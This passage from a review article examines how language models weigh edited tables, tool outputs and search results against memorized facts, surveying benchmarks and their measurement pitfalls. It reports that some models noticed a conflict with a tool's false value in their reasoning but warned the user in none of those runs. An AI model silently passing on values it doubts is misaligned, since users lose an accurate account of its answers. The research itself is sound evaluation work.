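Wang and Liu read the explanations that models gave when their answers changed between versions. They report that in many cases the model began to justify its answer with real-world facts instead of the values in the table. This is their most direct evidence that memory is responsible, but they don't count the cases. A model's explanation also may not reflect what produced its answer, as Zhang and Li (2026) note in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, citing earlier research.

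The memorization ratio can't be determined without the planned count of wrong answers that equal the original value. GPT-5.4-Mini got 31 of the 74 edited temporal questions wrong, so its ratio could be anywhere from 0, if none of those answers gave the original value, to 31/74 (42 percent), if all of them did.

The planned closed-book test would also help show whether the gap comes from memory. If it does, the gap should be large on questions whose original answer the model knows and close to zero on the rest. If the gap is just as large on facts the model never learned, the edits must be making the table harder to read.

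Models misread tables even when nobody has edited them. In *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) looked for responses that cite a wrong cell or leave out a row the question requires. On questions about Wikipedia tables, they found at least one such error in 5.71 percent of responses from gpt-oss-20b, 14.04 percent from Qwen3-8B and 46.48 percent from Llama4-Scout. In one example, a model confused the awards column with the organizations column. Telling Qwen3-8B not to omit, miscite or invent table content reduced its rate only to 12.50 percent.

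Such errors affect both versions of a table, but they don't cancel out when the tester subtracts one accuracy from the other if the model can make up for them from memory. Suppose a model loses its place between two tables on one join question in five, and then fills in the capital from memory. The remembered capital is correct for the original version, so the misreading doesn't lower accuracy there, but it is wrong for the edited version. The gap would be 20 points, and all the wrong answers would give the original value, even though the model never replaced a value it had read.

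*An Empirical Investigation of Robustness in Large Language Models under Tabular Distortions* (2026) tested models on damaged versions of Wikipedia tables and checked whether they could be answering from memory instead of repairing the damage. It found a negligible number of cases in which a model could recall the answer. In the logs of models that wrote code, no program had a remembered answer hard-coded. ContraTable's capitals, continents and stadiums are much easier to remember, so the gaps it found probably don't carry over to ordinary tables.

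When an edit reverses the answer to a yes/no question, every wrong answer is the original one, whether the model remembered it, miscounted or guessed. A tester should therefore leave these questions out of the memorization ratio. A model can also reach the right answer from wrong facts. Yang and colleagues found that 65.57 percent of responses with a table-reading error still reached the right answer on SciTab, where the answer is true or false, compared with 13.43 percent on TableBench, a set of open questions about tables. Wang and Liu guard against this by scoring the explanation along with the answer.

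### A judge with memories of its own

A simple program can't easily score explanations, so Wang and Liu use another language model, GPT-4o, as the judge. It receives the question, the response, and the correct answer with its supporting evidence, and marks the response right or wrong. Wang and Liu revised its instructions several times after checking its verdicts by hand.

A judge model may also grade answers from memory instead of from the reference it is given. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by changing the reference answers given to 13 judge models. In one example, the reference answer to a question about a goalkeeper is changed from Gianluigi Buffon to Jens Lehmann, so the judge should mark the response "Jens Lehmann" correct. On NQ-Open, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-4o accepted 71.2 percent of responses that matched a plausible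 replacement like this one, but only 26.8 percent of those that matched a replacement drawn at random from answers of the same type. When the reference and the response were both the real answer, it accepted about 95 percent.

A judge with this bias would reject correct answers to the edited questions and so widen the gap, even for a perfectly faithful model. GPT-4o also sometimes made the opposite mistake, which would narrow the gap, by accepting the real answer when the reference answer was different. It did this in 3.4 percent of the plausible cases and 8.3 percent of the random ones. Telling GPT-4o to rely only on the reference reduced its overall loss of accuracy from 37.3 to 22.5 points for random replacements. GPT-5 showed almost none of the bias, accepting at least 98.7 percent of responses that matched the reference.

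ContraTable's results suggest that the bias was small, at least for simple lookups. GPT-4o, the judge, marked all 61 edited lookups correct for both GPT-5.4-Mini and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. If it wrongly rejected one correct answer in twenty, a model that answered all 61 questions correctly would get a perfect score only about 4 percent of the time, yet two models got one. The supporting evidence that Wang and Liu gave the judge probably helped. GPT-4o may have been less reliable on long temporal questions, where it had to check an explanation covering several tables. A program that compares the short final answers would provide an independent check.

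### A larger test, and one with stronger systems

In *LLM-Symbolic Integration for Robust Temporal Tabular Reasoning* (2025), Kulkarni, Dixit and colleagues ran an earlier test with many more questions. They turned Wikipedia infoboxes about athletes into a database and generated questions such as how old Michael Phelps was when he last won an Olympic silver medal. They then changed some of the facts. Their test set has 578 original questions and 699 counterfactual ones. A program, not a judge model, marks an answer correct only if it matches exactly.

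Across seven ways of prompting a model with the table and question, GPT-4o's gap ranged from 9.33 to 23.05 points, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 6.31 to 12.99. The intervals are narrower than ContraTable's because there are more questions. For example, GPT-4o's largest gap has a simple interval of about 18 to 28 points.

The two sets of questions are not matched pairs, so the counterfactual set might just be harder. A second experiment gives some idea of how much harder. Kulkarni and colleagues had the models write a database query after seeing only the column names and types, then ran the query on the data. The models never saw the values and didn't supply the answers themselves, so they had little chance to replace a value with a remembered one. The gap was 2.96 to 4.28 points for GPT-4o and 0.16 to 3.56 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. If these small gaps reflect a difference in difficulty, that difference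 would account for only part of the larger gaps in the first experiment. But this is only a rough control, because a question that is hard to answer by reading may be easy to answer by query. Here too, the researchers don't report how many answers equal the original value.

GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro are old models, and ContraTable's two commercial models are light versions. Zhang and Li come closer to testing strong systems. They studied AI agents that analyze biological data by writing and running code, including agents built on Anthropic's Claude models. Their main test has 18 multiple-choice questions about which genes are active in individual cells. The agents worked with data files and saw the output of their own code, so the setting lies between a pasted table and a tool call.

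For every question, Zhang and Li made several versions of the data. One kept the evidence but shuffled and renamed the cells, so a faithful agent should give the same answer. Another removed the evidence, for example by deleting the gene in question. A third reversed the evidence, such as by moving a gene's activity to another cell type, so that a different answer became correct. For each version, they computed a statistic chosen in advance to confirm which answer the data supported. They dropped four of their 22 initial questions because those questions failed this check on the original data.

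The Claude agents answered 95 percent of the questions correctly with the data and 83 percent without any data. Zhang and Li also measured evidence-grounded accuracy, which counts a correct answer only if the same agent followed the evidence when it was reversed, and either changed its answer or said that the data couldn't settle the question when the evidence was missing. The agents scored 41 percent on this measure.

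In one run, Zhang and Li deleted the gene PECAM1 from the file and asked which gene identifies the cells that line blood vessels. The agent noticed that PECAM1 was missing but chose it anyway as "the only option left". The agent could have eliminated the other options instead of recalling a fact, which is a weakness of multiple-choice tests. Open questions like those in ContraTable don't have this problem.

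Hiding the gene names gave clearer evidence about memory. On ten of the tasks, agents followed the reversed evidence in 58 percent of runs when they could see the names, and in 93 percent when they could not. They were evidently able to do the analysis, so what they knew about the named genes probably kept them from following the data. Ten tasks is a small sample, and the biology is very different from facts about capitals and stadiums. But the result suggests that strong systems still have the problem when an answer takes more work than reading a single table cell.

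### What a decisive test would record

A better version of ContraTable could combine these methods by putting each question to the model under six conditions:

| Condition | In the France example | What the tester learns |
|---|---|---|
| No table | The question alone, asked several times | Whether the model remembers Paris |
| Original table | France's capital is Paris | Whether the model can answer the question at all |
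| Harmless change | The rows are in a new order | How much answers vary when nothing conflicts |
| Edited table | France's capital is Madrid, or another city under another random seed | Which value reaches the answer |
| Missing row | The table has no row for France | Whether the model fills the gap with Paris |
| Hidden names | "Country 17" has the capital Madrid | Whether the model can read the table when memory is no help |

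Hiding the names would distinguish a model that replaces values it has read from one that loses its place in the table and fills in values from memory. Suppose that both have memorized every capital and score 100 percent on the original join questions and 80 percent on the edited ones. With the names hidden, the first model should return to 100 percent, because it has no remembered values to substitute. The second should stay near 80 percent, because it still loses its place and can no longer fill in values from memory. Unfamiliar codes may make a table slightly harder to read, so the tester should hide the names in the original version too.

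The edited files also must not contain traces of the original values. While developing their test, Zhang and Li found that one agent had discovered a swap from a file name stored in a compressed file's header. Their data files also included precomputed summaries that still reflected the original evidence. A database can have similar traces in file names, comments and stored totals.

The tester should save the exact text of each answer and record whether it gives the edited value, the original value, both, a third value or none. A program can do most of this, leaving only unclear cases to a person or a judge model. The published results should include how many pairs changed in each direction, separately for facts the model did and didn't know closed-book. The test would also need more questions. ContraTable has 74 pairs at the temporal reasoning level, but at Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite's two accuracies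 there, the simple interval would exclude a gap of zero only with about 200.

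## What happens when models call tools

ContraTable puts the table in the prompt, whereas a model with a tool has to decide whether to call it and what to ask for. In some experiments it can also call the tool again to check the result. Most experiments with tool calls find that models tend to repeat what the tool returned, often even when the value is false and they can give the right one without the tool. Models also override the tool's result, but less often, and the rate depends on the model, the subject and how the researchers score the answers.

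### When the returned value is missing from the answer

Soni built ToolFailBench from 1,000 tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. In 750 of them, the model needs a tool, which returns a value different from the one a model is likely to remember. The other 250 are controls that the model should answer directly, even though the same tools are available.

The model reads the question and decides whether to call a tool. If the call is valid, a program returns the prepared value, and the model writes its answer with the tools switched off, so it can't make a second call to check a surprising value. Three raters then label the response, and the majority label is used. One rater is a rule-based program that looks for the returned value in the answer, and the other two are language models.

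The result-ignore rate is the share of the 750 tasks in which the model called the tool but didn't use the returned data. For 17 of the 19 models, it was between 0.67 and 5.48 percent, or roughly 5 to 41 tasks. It was higher for Llama-3.1-70B, at 11.17 percent, and Llama-3.1-8B, at 30.43 percent. Size alone doesn't explain the higher rates, because two Qwen2.5 models of similar sizes had rates of 2.02 and 5.11 percent. The Llama models also called tools unnecessarily on 77.73 and 98.39 percent of the control tasks, so a model can call tools often and still ignore their results.

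These rates understate how often a model ignores a value it has received, because the 750 tasks include those in which it never made a valid call. If s is the share of tasks without a valid call and i is the result-ignore rate, then

ignored returns per call = i / (1 − s)

For Llama-3.1-8B this gives 0.3043 / (1 − 0.2064), or 38.3 percent. The correction can also change how the models rank. Of the other 17, GPT-5.4-Mini has the highest rate per task. But Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct skipped twice as many calls and ignored 7.1 percent of the returns it received, compared with 6.4 percent for GPT-5.4-Mini.

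Differences of one or two percentage points between models mean little, because the raters' raw agreement on the result-ignore label was 86 percent. They disagreed on 14 percent of cases, and most of the models ignored a tool's result less often than that.

The subject seems to matter more. The median result-ignore rate of the 17 models, as counted by the rule-based program, was 12.24 percent in finance and 0.68 percent in cybersecurity. Soni suggests that models have plausible stock prices, price-earnings ratios and market values in memory, and that these compete with the returned figures. Scoring may also account for part of the difference, because the program marks a return as ignored if the expected value isn't in the answer, and a market value can be written in several ways. The three raters also agreed least on finance.

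Soni acknowledges that a model may ignore a returned value without answering from memory. Every task has a recorded value that the model is likely to remember, but the result-ignore label covers any answer that omits the returned value, including one that gives neither the returned value nor the remembered one.

### When the researcher knows which source is right

ToolFailBench treats the tool's value as correct. Outside a test, a model that always uses the tool's value, or always uses the value it remembers, will sometimes use the wrong one.

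Cheng and colleagues asked seven models the same questions twice, telling them to use only memory the first time and only tools the second. They then had each model resolve any disagreement between its two answers. Three of the five question sets (GSM8K, MATH-500 and AIME 2024) are mathematics problems, and the other two cover academic subjects. Using "memory" here therefore often means working something out without a calculator rather than recalling a fact.

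The two answers differed on 14.1 percent of questions for GPT-4o and on 83.2 percent for Groq-LLAMA-3 8B. Cheng and colleagues report an average of 49.8 percent, but the seven rates in their table average 39.9 percent.

Some of these disagreements probably arose because the model used its tools badly. The table's entries add up to an accuracy of 54.5 percent for QwQ from memory and only 26.7 percent with tools. Groq-LLAMA-3 8B fell from 48.8 to 11.9 percent. A working calculator shouldn't make a model that much worse at mathematics. GPT-4o improved with tools, from 76.9 to 81.4 percent.

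To find out which source a model prefers, Cheng and colleagues define two biases:

memory bias = P(final answer wrong | tool answer right, memory answer wrong)

tool bias = P(final answer wrong | tool answer wrong, memory answer right)

GPT-4o has a memory bias of 41.9 percent and a tool bias of 41.7 percent. By these formulas, it shows no bias toward either source over the other, and it resolves conflicts only slightly better than chance.

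The figures for other models don't show which source the models favor, because the discussion of the results departs from the formulas and describes tool bias as the share of all outputs in which the model relies too much on a tool. QwQ has a tool bias of 0.1 percent and a memory bias of 24.5 percent. By the formulas, it nearly always kept a right answer from memory and followed a right answer from a tool about three times in four. Cheng and colleagues conclude instead that it almost never defers to tools, but in that case the formulas would give it a memory bias close to 100 percent.

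Varlamov and colleagues avoid the problem in MemToC by choosing what the tool returns. They took 542 questions from ToolHop, a set of multi-step questions with verified answers at each step, and prepared a correct and an incorrect return for each. The incorrect return is the same type of answer as the correct one, such as another person or year. Each model first answers closed-book and has to guess if it doesn't know.

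If the model's own answer is Paris, it should say Paris whether the tool returns Paris or Madrid. If its own answer is Lyon, it should follow the tool when the tool returns Paris, but point out the conflict and decline to choose when the tool returns Madrid. MemToC thus judges answers by the truth about the world, whereas the employee who wants to know what the company's table contains would need to hear Madrid.

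The table shows what the models did in the three cases where the sources disagree, in percent.

| Model | Kept its right answer against a wrong tool | Followed a right tool over its wrong answer | Repeated the tool when both were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17.1 | 93.1 | 78.6 |
| gemma-2-9b-it | 9.2 | 86.3 | 79.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 6.5 | 91.8 | 86.0 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 10.9 | 86.0 | 78.4 |
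| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 21 | 96 | 85 |

The models followed the tool most of the time whether it was right or wrong. When the tool was right, Gemma failed to follow it in 13.7 percent of cases. When the tool was wrong, Gemma kept its own right answer in only 9.2 percent. If Gemma could tell correct results from wrong ones, the second figure would be well above the first. Qwen (8.2 and 6.5 percent) and Mistral (14.0 and 10.9 percent) showed the same pattern. The two Llama models were somewhat better at telling correct results from wrong ones. The comparison is rough, because the two cases involve different questions, and a model that doesn't follow a tool may have abstained or given a third answer.

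The 70-billion-parameter model still gave up its own right answer in about four out of five conflicts. Its better results may not be due to size, because it belongs to a newer generation than the smaller Llama, and Varlamov and colleagues ran it only once, in a compressed version.

The wording of the instructions affected the rates as much as the choice of model. Across three versions of the instructions, the share of right answers that a model kept varied by 7 to 15 points, and Qwen had the highest share under one version and the lowest under another. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct followed correct returns 9.3 points less often when Varlamov and colleagues removed a line telling it that it couldn't call the tool again, even though that line had nothing to do with reliability.

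Two annotators read 120 responses in which a model had given the tool's wrong value. None of the responses acknowledged that the value conflicted with what the model remembered, so users had no sign that it was wrong.

### How wrong a return has to be

Varlamov and colleagues also tried false values that were further from the truth but still believable, such as a person from a different period or country. None of the four smaller instruction-tuned models kept its right answer significantly more often with these values.

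Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that counted table-reading errors, studied a wider range of errors in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*. They tested 14 models with three tools: a web search, a code executor, and a sub-agent (a second language model that summarizes documents for the first).

The search tool test used 418 questions from FreshQA, which includes facts that never change and facts that change quickly. One question asked for the chancellor of Germany. The agents wrote their own queries and could search repeatedly. Before the results reached the agent, another language model rewrote them to support one of three kinds of false answer, and the researchers made sure that the right answer no longer appeared.

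| False answer | Example | Adoption rate | Displacement of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Taken from an unrelated question | 11 | 12.6% | 6.6% |
| Invented or impossible | Teslan Fengrave | 36.9% | 26.8% |

The adoption rate is the share of false tool returns whose false content appears in the model's final answer. Displacement is the same share, counted only on questions the model answered correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts. Yang and colleagues call displacement the "override rate", but it measures how often the tool's value replaces the model's answer, not how often the model overrides the tool.

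The invented answers succeeded about three times as often as answers taken from unrelated questions. One likely reason is that a number can't be a chancellor, but an unfamiliar name could belong to someone who took office after the model was trained. A value's fit with the question seems to matter more than whether the model has seen it before.

Adopting a search result over a remembered answer is often sensible, especially for a fact that changes quickly. The adoption rate was highest for such facts. The displacement rate is better evidence of a problem, because it covers only questions the model had answered correctly unaided. Even for facts that never change, plausible search results displaced more than half of the correct answers. All 14 models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth when unaided, but several answered Albert II after a search.

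With the code executor, being out of date is no excuse. Yang and colleagues gave the agents 300 arithmetic problems and altered every number that the executor printed. If the true output is o, the agent receives

o′ = s × o × r or o′ = s × o / r, with r = 1 + p/100

Here p sets the size of the error, and s is either 1 or −1, so half of the outputs change sign. For example, if the true result is 144 and p is 25, the agent receives 180, 115.2, −180 or −115.2. p ranges from 1 to 100 in the milder condition and from 101 to 10,000 in the harsher one.

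The models solved 85.3 percent of the problems on their own. They adopted the false result in 35.5 percent of cases in the milder condition and 24.5 percent in the harsher one. On problems they had solved on their own, the rates were 33.5 and 22.7 percent. They adopted false results less often when the sign had changed. When the sign stayed the same, they adopted about half of the false results in the milder condition, even on problems they could solve.

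Individual models differed widely from the averages. On problems each model could solve, Muse-Glimmer-30B adopted 4.7 percent of the milder false results, Gemini-3.7-flash 7.1 percent and GPT-5.4-nano 60.2 percent. GPT-5.4-nano had solved 93.6 percent of the problems without the tool, so weak arithmetic doesn't explain its rate. The agents' instructions to use the executor may have contributed.

Nearly every model called the executor more often when its outputs were false, which suggests that many agents detected a problem. The extra calls couldn't help much, because the same factor applied to every call on a problem, so repeating a calculation gave the same false number and seemed to confirm it.

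The reasoning that some models wrote before answering gives more direct evidence of doubt. Among 355 runs in which Qwen3-30B-Think adopted a milder false result from the executor, its final reasoning mentioned a conflict in 312 and the correct value in 259, but the model warned the user in none of the 355. The conflict count includes remarks about rounding and formatting, so the mentions of the correct value are stronger evidence. Across all models with the search tool and the executor, only 4.2 percent of the answers that adopted false content included a warning, and most of those answers came from Muse.

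The third tool, the sub-agent, returned five-sentence summaries of papers and novels. When Yang and colleagues replaced a main claim in a summary with a false one, the agents passed it on in 40.1 percent of cases. In a harder test, agents used a sub-agent's report to answer four-choice questions about long documents, and adopted the false answer in 94.7 percent of cases. Displacement was 91.9 percent. But the models got only 40.3 percent of these questions right without a report, and guessing would give 25 percent, so some of the displaced answers may have been lucky guesses.

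Errors matter more when one tool's output feeds into another. On 54 tasks, six models had to look up a fact and then use it in a calculation. When the tools returned correct results, the models got 98 to 99 percent right. When both tools returned plausible errors, accuracy fell to 19.8 percent with one pair of tools and 26.2 percent with the other.

Most of the 14 models are small or inexpensive, so Yang and colleagues repeated the plausible search test with four stronger commercial models on 90 of the questions.

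| Model | Adoption rate | Displacement of correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 52.0% | 36.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.3% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.2% | 40.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 48.9% | 34.9% |

These rates are lower than the averages for the 14 models, but the stronger models still abandoned at least a third of their correct answers. The figures are imprecise. For Claude Sonnet 5, the 95 percent interval for displacement runs from 13.6 to 54.5 percent. Each model also answered each question only once without the tool, so a lucky guess counts as a correct answer.

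### One behavior, two scores

GPT-5.4-mini was tested both in ToolFailBench and in Yang and colleagues' experiments with false returns. In ToolFailBench, it used the returned value correctly, without adding invented details, in 92.2 percent of its calls, which Soni counts as success. In the other experiments, it adopted 72.0 percent of the plausible false search results and 48.8 percent of the milder false calculations, which Yang and colleagues count as failure. In both cases, the model repeated a value that conflicted, or probably conflicted, with its own knowledge.

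| Situation | Answer that counts as right | How often models gave the tool's value |
|---|---|---|
| Soni: 17 models, leaving out the two Llamas | The tool's value | 91 to 99% of valid calls |
| Varlamov and colleagues: tool right, own answer wrong | The tool's value | 86.0 to 93.1% |
| Varlamov and colleagues: both wrong | Neither value | 78.4 to 86.0% |
| Yang and colleagues: plausible false search result | The true value | 68.0% on average |
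| Yang and colleagues: calculation wrong by a factor of up to 2 | The true value | 35.5% on average |

A model that copied every return word for word would do very well on Soni's result-ignore rate and as badly as possible on adoption, while a model that called its tools but always answered from memory would do the opposite. Neither score can identify a model that uses good returns and rejects bad ones. MemToC can, because it includes both good and bad returns and checks what the model can answer from memory.

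Models usually follow the tool in the first four rows of the table, and arithmetic is the main exception. A model can check a calculation by redoing it, but it can't check a name or a date that way. Yang and colleagues found further evidence for this when they gave six models the same false outputs in a different form. The models adopted 40.2 percent of the false calculations when these came from the executor, but only 1.8 percent when the user supplied them and 3.8 percent when they appeared as background text. For search results, the three rates were much closer, between 75.4 and 82.7 percent. The conditions also differed in which tools the model could use, so the source of the text may not account for the whole difference.

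For calculations, then, pasted text is a poor guide to how models treat a tool.

Differences between the tests may also explain why some overriding rates don't match. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had similar rates in both, ignoring 7.1 percent of the returns it received in ToolFailBench and failing to follow 8.2 percent of the correct ones in MemToC. But the small Llama-3.1 model ignored 38.3 percent in ToolFailBench, while its instruction-tuned version failed to follow only 6.9 percent of correct returns in MemToC. The questions, instructions and answer formats all differ, and neither study shows which of these matters. A developer therefore can't assume that a model's overriding rate in one set-up will hold in another.

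### Seeing a value without answering with it

A model's answer can differ from what a tool returned even when the model remembers nothing relevant. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (Zhang, Chundur and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that run PHREEQC, a program that simulates chemical reactions in water. The agents answered 158 multiple-choice questions about results such as the acidity (pH) after a reaction. The numerical options usually differ only in the last digit, so an agent has to run the simulation. Without the simulation, no model got more than 46.2 percent right.

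PHREEQC writes a long report. In one condition the tool returned the report's text directly. In another it saved the report as a file and returned a table of contents, and the agent had to open the parts it wanted. An agent can also have PHREEQC write chosen values to a second file with more digits.

In one run, the report gave a pH of 2.751 and the agent's own file gave 2.75065. The agent, GPT-5.1, never opened the report. It read its own file, truncated the number to 2.750 instead of rounding it to 2.751, and chose 2.750 as its answer, which was wrong.

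Zhang and colleagues found that when the report came as a file, the three GPT models left it unopened in 42 to 60 percent of runs, compared with 10.5 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. When rounding the number led to the right option and truncating it led to a wrong one, GPT-5.2 chose the wrong option in 26 of 35 cases, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 1 of 35.

PHREEQC always gives the same output for the same input, so Zhang and colleagues could rerun all 11,007 simulations and find the step at which each run went wrong. They divide accuracy on the numerical questions into three stages:

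accuracy = p × s × c + u

Here p is the share of runs in which the agent's simulation produced the right value, s is the share of those runs in which the agent saw the value, and c is the share of the runs where it saw the value in which it then gave that value as its answer. The last term, u, covers right answers the agent gave without seeing the value.

For GPT-5.2, p was 65.0 percent with the report in the input and 62.5 percent with it in a file, so the simulations were almost as good. A smaller share saw the right value (90.7 percent, down from 96.6), and a smaller share answered with it (82.4 percent, down from 95.3). The product of the three stages fell from about 60 to 47 percent. If the last stage had stayed at 95.3 percent, the product would have been 54 percent, so more than half of the loss occurred after the agent had seen the right value.

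In a further test that kept the simulation the same, Zhang and colleagues stopped GPT-5.2 after its first successful simulation on each of 131 questions. They then continued each run once with the report in the input and once with the table of contents instead. Over three repeats, the model answered 71.2 percent of questions correctly with the report and 61.8 percent with the table of contents.

The report gave 2.751, but the agent took its answer, 2.750, from another file that the same simulation had produced. A tester who compared only the report with the final answer might blame memory for the difference. To diagnose overriding in an agent that works with files, a tester needs to know which text the agent read before it answered, as well as what the tool produced.

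### Searching for what the model already believes

Memory can also influence an answer before the tool returns anything. An agent that suspects the answer is Paris may search for pages about Paris and miss evidence for Madrid. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tests search agents for this habit.

BrowseComp is a set of difficult questions meant to require long web searches. Without tools, MiniMax M2.5 correctly answered 44.5 percent of them in at least one of four attempts. A model can therefore score well on BrowseComp partly from memory, just as it can on a table of real capitals.

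They then used a version with a fixed library of documents and removed every document that supported the right answer. The agents could still search, but they found only irrelevant or misleading pages. All six models did worse than they had without search. On average they answered 6.2 percent of the questions correctly, down from 26.1 percent, and Kimi-K2.6 fell from 25.5 to 2.3 percent.

This result is closer to accepting a wrong tool value than to overriding a right one. The models could produce the right answer from memory, but after an unsuccessful search they gave a different answer or none. Some of the drop in score may reflect reasonable caution, since an agent that reported finding no evidence would also score zero.

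The search records show that in more than half of the queries, the key information first appeared in the model's own reasoning and not in anything it had retrieved. The share rose above 60 percent later in the search. When a search did return a document supporting the right answer, that evidence appeared in the model's reasoning or answer within the next three rounds only 24.7 to 32.2 percent of the time, depending on the model. *LiveBrowseComp* presents this as a failure to use evidence. These percentages don't measure how often models replace evidence with memory, because an agent that passes over a document may not have put a remembered value in its place.

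The researchers wrote 335 new questions to keep models from answering from memory. Each question depends on at least one fact from the previous 90 days, and the researchers left out widely covered events. The facts come from sources such as earthquake records, film databases and lists of software vulnerabilities. Without tools, every model scored below 2 percent.

With search, the 11 models scored between 28.0 and 43.2 percent on the new questions, compared with 51.4 to 77.3 percent on BrowseComp. The paper describes the drop as roughly 25 to 40 points, but the drops in its table range from 13.8 to 35.8. DeepSeek v3.2 had the smallest drop and moved from last place to sixth. People who tried both sets using only web search solved 30 percent of the BrowseComp questions and 31 percent of the new ones, so the new questions don't seem to be harder to research.

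The most likely explanation for the drop is that memory had helped the models answer the older questions. The new facts are both recent and obscure, so the drop doesn't separate the effect of a fact's age from the effect of how widely known it is.

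## Why famous entities are harder to overwrite

France appears in far more text than Tuvalu, so a model has many more chances to learn that Paris is the capital of France than that Funafuti is the capital of Tuvalu. If repetition strengthens a remembered value, a false capital in a table should displace Funafuti more easily than Paris. Studies of models reading passages and short statements partly support this. But the effect depends heavily on how the question is presented to the model, and one study found that how often a fact changes matters more than how well known it is.

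### How to measure fame

Companies rarely publish the text they train their models on, so researchers usually estimate how often an entity appears in it, most commonly from Wikipedia page views. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) sorted 450 PopQA questions by the monthly page views of each question's subject, which ranged from 27 to 492,490.

Because the training text of the Pythia models is public, Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024) could count how often an entity and the answer to a question about it appeared there within 50 words of each other, as they report in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*. Fouilhé and colleagues needed one measure for 31 models, most of them trained on private text, so they used the frequency of each country's name in a mix of web pages, Wikipedia and news.

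Du and colleagues count how often the parts of a particular fact appear together, such as France and Paris, whereas page views and word frequency describe only the entity. A star footballer's page may get a million views even though few texts mention his height.

Models don't always know more about famous entities. *Beyond Questions* (2026) ranked entities by their number of statements in Wikidata, a public database of facts, and measured each model's recall, the share of reference facts it could produce. DeepSeek V3.2's recall rose from 35.4 percent for the least popular group to 47.2 percent for the most popular, while Llama 4 Scout's recall was about 9 percent in every group.

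### Why exposure should strengthen memory

A model gives each possible answer a probability. Training on many texts that pair France with Paris should make Paris a very probable answer for the capital, leaving little probability for any other city. Fewer texts name the capital of a small country or the birthplace of a minor player, so the model spreads its probability over several candidates. A false value in a table then needs a smaller increase in probability to become the most likely answer.

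The following numbers are invented to illustrate this. Suppose that reading the table multiplies the odds of the edited value against the original one by a fixed factor:

odds after reading = odds before reading × factor

| | Famous fact | Obscure fact |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the original value before reading | 0.99 | 0.2 |
| Probability of the edited value before reading | 0.001 | 0.05 |
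| Odds of edited to original before reading | 1 to 990 | 1 to 4 |
| Odds after a factor of 1,000 | about 1 to 1 | 250 to 1 |
| Odds after a factor of 1,000,000 | about 1,000 to 1 | 250,000 to 1 |

With a factor of 1,000, the model overrides the table about half the time on the famous fact and almost never on the obscure one. With a factor of 1,000,000, it nearly always follows the table on both. A tester who saw only those answers would find no effect of fame, even though the famous fact is still much better established in the model's memory.

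The edited value's starting probability also matters. If it were 0.01 instead of 0.001 for the famous fact, a factor of 1,000 would make the odds about 10 to 1 in favor of the edit.

The illustration assumes that the table has the same influence in both cases. A false capital of France might make the whole table look unreliable, which would reduce its influence for famous facts and widen the difference.

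### Persuasion and susceptibility

Du and colleagues turned this idea into two scores. The persuasion score measures how much a particular context c changes the model's probabilities for its answers a to a query q about an entity e:

ψ(c, q(e)) = Σₐ p(a | c, q(e)) × log [p(a | c, q(e)) / p(a | q(e))]

Here p(a | c, q(e)) is the probability of an answer given the context, and p(a | q(e)) is its probability averaged over all contexts. The score is zero if the context makes no difference.

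The susceptibility score belongs to the entity. It is the average persuasion score over contexts, weighted by how likely each one is:

χ(q(e)) = Σ_c p(c) × ψ(c, q(e)) = I(C; A | q(e))

The last expression is the mutual information between the context C and the answer A for that query. It measures how much knowing the context reduces uncertainty about the answer. With H for entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty, the same quantity is

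χ(q(e)) = H(A | q(e)) − H(A | C, q(e))

For example, suppose a model sees one of ten tables, each with a different false capital for France. If it always follows the table, the susceptibility is ln 10, or about 2.30 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If it always answers Paris, the susceptibility is 0. If it follows each table half the time and otherwise answers Paris, as with the famous fact above, the susceptibility is 1.15. For the obscure fact, it is 2.29.

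Susceptibility scores count any change that a context causes in a model's answers, even a switch from Paris to an unrelated city. They are therefore not simply the reverse of an overriding rate.

To test the scores, Du and colleagues took 122 relations, such as a country's official language, from the knowledge graph YAGO. For each relation they used 50 real entities and 50 that GPT-4 had invented. They wrote 600 short contexts per relation, some neutral, some assertive ("Definitely, the capital of ...") and some negative. They expected real entities to be less susceptible than invented ones, because a model should have learned something about the real ones in training.

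In Pythia-6.9B, real entities were significantly less susceptible, as predicted, for 73 of the 122 relations with open questions and for 61 with yes/no questions. Du and colleagues suspect that the model knew too little about the real entities in the other relations. The difference generally grew with model size, and the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, showed none.

Comparing real entities with invented ones shows whether having some knowledge of an entity matters, but not whether the degree of fame does. Among real entities, susceptibility was only weakly correlated (−0.23) with the number of times the entity and answer appeared together. Very familiar entities seldom had high susceptibility scores, while obscure ones had both high and low scores. Fame therefore seems to limit how susceptible an entity can be without determining its score.

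The design also makes the scores hard to apply to a table. Each entity appeared in only 6 of the 600 contexts, so its susceptibility score mostly reflects contexts about other entities. A table row about France is more relevant to a question about France than those contexts are, and Du and colleagues found that relevant contexts were consistently more persuasive. They also used only next-token probabilities, which can't distinguish two answers that begin with the same token.

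### Confidence and the size of the error

*ClashEval* looks at how confident a model is in its remembered answer, regardless of how famous the entity is. Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o write questions from web pages about drug doses, news, years, sports records, names and places. They made ten false versions of each number or year and three of each name or place, then tested six models on documents containing the true and false answers.

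| Model | Gave the document's false value when its own answer was right | Kept its own wrong answer when the document was right |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 4.2% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 7.4% |
| Llama-3 | 52.9% | 4.1% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 4.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 5.7% |

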